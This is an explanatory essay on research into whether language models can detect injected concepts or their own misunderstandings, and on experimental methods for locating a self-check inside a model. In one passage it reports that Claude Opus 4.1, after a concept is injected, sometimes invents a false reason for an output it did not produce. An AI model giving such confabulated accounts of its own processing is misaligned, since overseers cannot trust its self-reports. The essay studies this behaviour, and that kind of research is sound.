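Llama was more likely to report an injection when there had been one, so its answers had some relation to the cause. But it was almost as likely to blame a real injection on the prompt, even at the layer and strength that gave the most accurate answers. Answers from other models and with other wordings also didn't reliably distinguish the two conditions.

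Zou and colleagues argue that the models don't have a completely general anomaly detector. When they replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same size, the models located them less often than guessing would predict, and reported a position no more often than they did without an injection, so size alone was not enough. However, the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, and had not selected the random vectors this way. Many random vectors may also point in directions that the model hardly uses. The result is compatible with a detector that responds to unusual content but ignores meaningless noise. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 detected random vectors on 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were much stronger than the concept vectors that worked best.

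The two groups also disagree about what detecting an anomaly would show. Singh and colleagues think a model can be sensitive to irregularity without representing its own processing. Zou and colleagues think detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, provided that the model's report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. Singh and colleagues wouldn't count success even on their own test as proof, because a model that could tell tampering from a strange prompt might do so with a simple rule about activations.

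### Anomalies and misunderstandings

A detector that responded only to tampering would be useless to a reader, so it helps that this one also responds to strange prompts. But a demand to talk about apples is easy to understand, so a model that flags it as unusual hasn't recognised a failure of comprehension.

Conversely, a failure of comprehension may not produce an unusual internal state. A model that takes "the bill" to mean one particular law has an interpretation that fits the question well enough, and so does a reader who doesn't notice that a question names Moses instead of Noah. A process that compares internal states with the context might find nothing wrong in either case. It would be more likely to detect a problem with a garbled sentence or an obvious contradiction.

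Weak evidence suggests that Gemma's detector isn't tuned to confusion. Macar and colleagues took the average difference between the vectors for concepts Gemma often detected and those for concepts it usually missed, then looked at which words this difference made more or less likely. It favoured "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous". One might expect the opposite if the detector had developed to register confusion, although a few associated words are only a rough guide to what a vector represents.

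The models were not trained on concept injection, so whatever detects it probably developed for another purpose. Lindsey points out that tracking whether text is likely, given what came before, helps a model to predict the next word. Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how such a check might work. Lindsey asked Claude which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say this, Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it called the word an accident less often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread.

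Injecting the concept after the answer didn't have this effect, so the model seems to compare the word with its earlier activations, much as Roelofs's speakers compare a planned word with the concept they selected. This is closer to an ordinary self-check than noticing an injected vector is, but it checks what the model has said rather than what it has understood. The check was also most sensitive to injections just over halfway through the network, rather than two-thirds of the way, so it may be a separate mechanism.

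Models can also miss a lasting disturbance that is easy to detect from outside. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, studied quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. The title refers to a condition in which patients are unaware of an impairment such as paralysis. A probe of the activations could tell 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model apart with almost perfect accuracy after the first layer. The models couldn't reliably report whether they were quantised, even when they could read their own earlier answers. Further training taught them to report their precision, but they failed with quantisation methods they hadn't trained on. They had apparently learned to label particular traces in their activations rather than to recognise quantisation in general.

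Even detecting an injected concept depends heavily on which question the model is asked. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. A reader who stops understanding a text needs a check that works without such a question. Macar and colleagues identified Gemma's gates by their effect on the answer to a question about injected thoughts. It is not known whether the gates change anything when Gemma reads a paragraph that it can't follow.

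## Which combination of results would settle where the check happens

A researcher could test whether Gemma's gates matter when the model can't follow a paragraph by disabling them and counting how often the model asks for help. If the requests stopped, the gates might have been detecting the failure to understand, passing on the result of a check made elsewhere in the model, or only helping the model to write a request. Distinguishing between these explanations would take several experiments.

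### Five hypotheses and four tests

Suppose a system carries out written instructions and usually asks for help when it has misunderstood one. Researchers suspect that one part of it, the candidate, does the checking. There are five main hypotheses:

1. No check: the system doesn't use any information about its own comprehension. An observer notices it struggling and prompts the requests, like the tutor who watched the student through a camera.
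2. Surface cue: the system responds to features of the text, such as long words.
3. Direct readout: the signal that produces the interpretation also triggers the request, for instance when two interpretations are equally strong.
4. Separate check: a second-order process evaluates the interpretation.
5. Distributed check: many parts each contribute a little, and no single site does the checking.

The first test keeps the input the same and changes how well the system understands it. For example, "Ask the best boy for a stinger" contains only common words, but a newcomer to a film set probably won't know that the best boy is the chief lighting technician's assistant and a stinger is an extension cord. Researchers could give the system this instruction before and after teaching it the terms. They could also remove the candidate site, or transplant its state from a case the system misunderstood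 into one it understood. Finally, they could damage comprehension and leave the candidate site intact.

| Hypothesis | Same input, better comprehension | Candidate removed | Candidate's state transplanted | Comprehension damaged, candidate spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | requests change only if the observer sees a difference | requests change only if the observer sees a difference | requests change only if the observer sees a difference | more mistakes; extra requests only if the observer notices |
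| Surface cue | fewer mistakes, same requests | requests stop, comprehension intact | false requests if the other text contained the cue | more mistakes, same requests |
| Direct readout | fewer mistakes and requests | comprehension and requests both suffer | false requests, and the interpretation changes too | damage also alters the signal; confident mistakes bring no request |
| Separate check | fewer mistakes and requests | requests stop, comprehension intact | false requests, same interpretation | more requests, matching the new mistakes |
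| Distributed check | fewer mistakes and requests | little change | little or no effect | more requests, less accurate if the damage spreads |

No single test distinguishes all five hypotheses. For example, removing the candidate has the same result whether it detects long words or evaluates comprehension. Teaching the system new terms distinguishes those two hypotheses, but not a direct readout from a separate check. The last two hypotheses can both be true, since a second-order process could involve many parts.

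### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

We can test whether the candidate is necessary for the requests by removing it. Transplanting its state tests whether that state is sufficient to cause a request when the rest of the system is working normally.

Suppose the system misunderstands 10 of 100 instructions and asks for help with 8 of them. Without the candidate, it still misunderstands 10 but asks for help with only one. The candidate therefore seems necessary for the requests but not for comprehension. But checking might just be more fragile than comprehension, so any mild damage would affect it first.

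To rule this out, researchers need a case with the opposite pattern. Suppose damage elsewhere makes the system misunderstand 50 instructions, and it asks for help with 40 of them. Comprehension is now much worse, but the system still catches 80% of its misunderstandings, so fragility can't explain both results.

This pattern is a double dissociation. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) say it occurs when damage to one region impairs one behaviour but not another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Silencing the frontopolar cortex in macaques impaired their bets but not their memories, which is only half of this pattern.

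A double dissociation would count strongly against a direct readout, because damage to a shared signal should affect both comprehension and requests. But the lack of one wouldn't rule out a second-order process, since some second-order theories don't require the two processes to be separable. For this reason, Singh and colleagues treat separability as a practical sign of second-order representation, not as part of its definition.

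### The Chinese Room with pages missing

We can apply the same tests to the Chinese Room with two slots, where the man answers English cards himself and uses the rulebook for Chinese ones. Suppose he has the rulebook that requires him to check his notes for a completed interpretation before answering, and to ask for the story again if he finds none. After a story about a burnt hamburger, someone posts "Do you know what we've been discussing?" through both slots.

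| Change | Answer in English | Answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | not aware of any discussion, but suspects a language program | "Of course I know" |
| Remove the pages for interpreting stories | still can't name a topic | asks to hear the story again |
| Remove the pages for checking the notes | still can't name a topic | no proper answer, though questions about the hamburger still work |
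| Impair the man's memory | doesn't remember any symbols or rules | "Of course I know" |
| Teach the man Chinese | "Yes, a burnt hamburger" | "Of course I know" |
| Swap in notes from a garbled story | still can't name a topic | asks to hear the story again |

Removing the pages for interpreting stories also reveals whether the rulebook contains a self-check. A simpler rulebook that always answered "Of course" when asked whether it understood the story would still do so, even if the room could no longer say whether the customer had eaten the hamburger. Researchers could therefore distinguish it from a rulebook with a self-check without reading either one.

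The memory test uses Zinbiel's example of a man who can remember only the last rule he followed. The Chinese answer stays the same because the notes about the story are on paper. The English answer changes but still amounts to "no", so a researcher who recorded only "yes" or "no" would miss the effect. The effect would be clearer with a story the man had read in English. With a normal memory he could say he had understood it, but with the impairment he wouldn't remember that there had been a story.

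A reader commenting on Zinbiel's essay suggested putting a man who speaks Chinese in the room. If he follows the rulebook, the room's Chinese answers stay the same, but he can also report in English what the conversation was about. This is the first test in the table of hypotheses, because the cards stay the same and only the man's comprehension changes. Researchers could also post a Chinese card through the English slot. The man who knows no Chinese would reply that it meant nothing to him and ask whether it was for the other slot.

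The changes to the rulebook and the man's memory form a double dissociation between the two verdicts, confirming that each has its own source.

These results would not settle whether the room understands Chinese. Searle and a supporter of the virtual mind reply would predict the same answers in every row. They disagree about whether the process that produces "Of course I know" amounts to understanding, and the interventions only show what that answer depends on.

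The example also shows that a part can be necessary for a check without being where the check happens. If the man fell ill, neither slot would produce an answer. As Zinbiel points out, the room depends completely on the man, who hardly depends on it. Someone who tested only whether the man was necessary might conclude that the Chinese verdict was his.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording found the same problem in a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console and disabled its transistors one at a time to see whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game.

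If removing a transistor from a processor stops only Donkey Kong from running, a neuroscientist might conclude that it is a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call this kind of conclusion "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary numbers, that each game uses differently. Similarly, if removing part of a model stops it from asking for help, the model might need that part to write any question. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model can still ask a user's name or write a quiz.

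Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have meant more if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Isolating one operation in a brain is difficult because even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement.

### Changing a fact where it isn't stored

An intervention can also succeed in a place that normally has little to do with the behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 28-layer language model.

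They first used causal tracing, a form of patching, to find where the model carried each fact. In one example, the model completed "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding noise to the name "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

Next, they edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger traces there (r = −0.13), although one might expect them to work better if tracing shows where a fact is stored. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

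The edits were more than 96% successful on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and the tracing results never explained more than about another 3% of the variation. The relationship was strongest when the editing task used the same noisy input as the tracing.

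Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that has built up in others. They still think tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but that is a different question from where an edit can change its answer.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found that even an edit to a single attention head can mislead about where a behaviour is located. Researchers picked 24 heads at random and searched for the change to each that would best make the model more truthful. Five of these edits worked as well as one at the site that localisation had identified, although probes could detect little about truthfulness in any of the five heads.

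A vector that makes a model say "I don't understand" might work at many sites, including some that play no part in noticing a misunderstanding. A fair test would require the same effort to find effective vectors at other sites. Transplanting a state is less open to this objection because the system itself produced that state.

### Backups, rivals and repairs

Removing a part may have no effect because another part does the same job. Suppose a system has two self-checks, and each can catch every misunderstanding. A researcher who removed them one at a time would see no change and conclude that neither mattered. Removing both at once would show that the system needs at least one of them.

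Fakhar and Hilgetag deal with this by removing parts in many combinations and calculating each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for sharing out credit within a group. One way to calculate it is to add the parts back in random orders and average how much part *i* improves performance when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \text{average of } \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*S* is the set of parts already in place, and *v* is the system's performance with only those parts working. In the example, whichever check is added first raises detection from 0 to 100%, and the other adds nothing. Each check is added first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 50 percentage points.

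They tested the method on a small neural network that played Space Invaders and scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Silencing one neuron, neuron 0, made little difference, but cutting only its connection to itself damaged play more than cutting any other connection. A neuron without its usual feedback may send harmful signals, while a silenced neuron sends none. When the researchers removed neurons in combination, neuron 0 was the most influential.

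A second lesion can undo the effect of the first. In animals this is called the Sprague effect, and Fakhar and Hilgetag found a few pairs in their network that behaved this way. If removing one part stops a system from asking for help, but removing another part as well brings the requests back, the first part can't have been essential to the check. It may have been inhibiting the second part, which suppresses requests. A double dissociation can't rule out this possibility, because it relies on damaging one region at a time.

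Jonas and Kording note that other regions may take over from a damaged one, so a patient who monitors comprehension normally a year after a stroke may have relied on the damaged region before the stroke. Silencing a region with a drug for an hour leaves less time for other regions to take over. But local damage can also disturb distant regions, even those with no direct connection to the damaged one, so a loss of monitoring right after the damage doesn't prove that the damaged region performed the check.

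### What belongs to the mechanism?

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a general test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole system does, and vice versa. For example, blood flow in the brain increases during many mental tasks. Craver argued that this increase isn't part of the mechanism for a task if people can still do the task when something prevents it.

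The part of a system that performs the self-check should change when comprehension fails, and altering that part should change how the system responds to the failure. Recordings alone could show only the first of these.

Critics object to manipulating the whole to change a part. Craver borrowed the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which an ideal intervention on one thing can affect another only through the first. But nobody can change a whole system's activity without also changing some of its parts. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argue that the test therefore implies either that no part ever belongs to a mechanism or that belonging to one is a kind of causation.

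In practice, such interventions are "fat-handed", meaning they change several things at once. A confusing paragraph, for example, may change a student's pulse and facial expression as well as her self-check. According to *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, these interventions can't establish which parts belong to the mechanism unless further restrictions are added.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) replaces manipulation of the whole with manipulation of its input. Its example is a worm that backs away from a tap on the head. Researchers can tap the head and see whether a certain neuron fires. They can also silence the neuron and see whether the worm still backs away from a tap, or stimulate the neuron without a tap and see whether the worm backs away. If all three experiments succeed, the neuron lies causally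 between the tap and the movement, which on this account makes it part of the mechanism.

They add that the neuron's activity must match across the experiments. For example, brushing a worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but that doesn't mean brushing can kill it. Some steering experiments, such as those by Ferrando and colleagues on unknown names, may not meet this condition, because adding a very large vector may put the model in a state that ordinary questions never produce.

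Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the revised test can identify parts of a mechanism but can't rule anything out. Craver and his co-authors accept that some parts fail it. For example, either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one has no effect, but both belong to the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini also argue that the new account turns an explanation of how parts make up a whole into an ordinary causal explanation.

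The second objection matters less for locating a self-check, because researchers are looking for a causal path from the misunderstanding to the request. The first is more serious, because a candidate that fails the test may still be where the check happens if a backup elsewhere takes over.

### Relaying a verdict or reaching one

Suppose the editor in the translation office writes "unclear" on a slip whenever a translation makes no sense, and a messenger takes the slip to the customer and asks for an explanation. If the messenger is away, the requests stop but the translations are as good as before. If someone gives him an old slip, he makes a false request. If the translation program gets worse, he makes more requests. The messenger would pass every test for a separate check, and he is a causal link between the bad translation and the request, even though he only delivers the editor's judgment.

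A part of a brain or a model could be a bottleneck of this kind. Researchers can test for this by looking for other effects of the check. If a student with a disabled brain region no longer asks for help but still rereads the paragraphs she hasn't understood, the region was probably needed for asking and not for noticing. Researchers can also look for an earlier part that already represents the result of the check, transplant its state, and see whether the later part changes to match.

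Finding information earlier in the system isn't enough to locate the check, however, because a probe can combine many weak signals that the system itself hasn't yet combined. Similarly, someone who could see every ballot in an election could predict the result before the count. The count would also be a bottleneck, but one where the result is reached. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* interprets the gates in Gemma as this kind of bottleneck.

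Transplanting the states of earlier parts could help show whether a later part performs the check or only passes on its result. If many earlier parts each shift the outcome slightly and none determines it alone, the check probably happens where their effects are combined. If the state of one earlier part is enough to decide the outcome, the later part is probably only passing on the result, and researchers should repeat the tests with the earlier part as the candidate location for the check.
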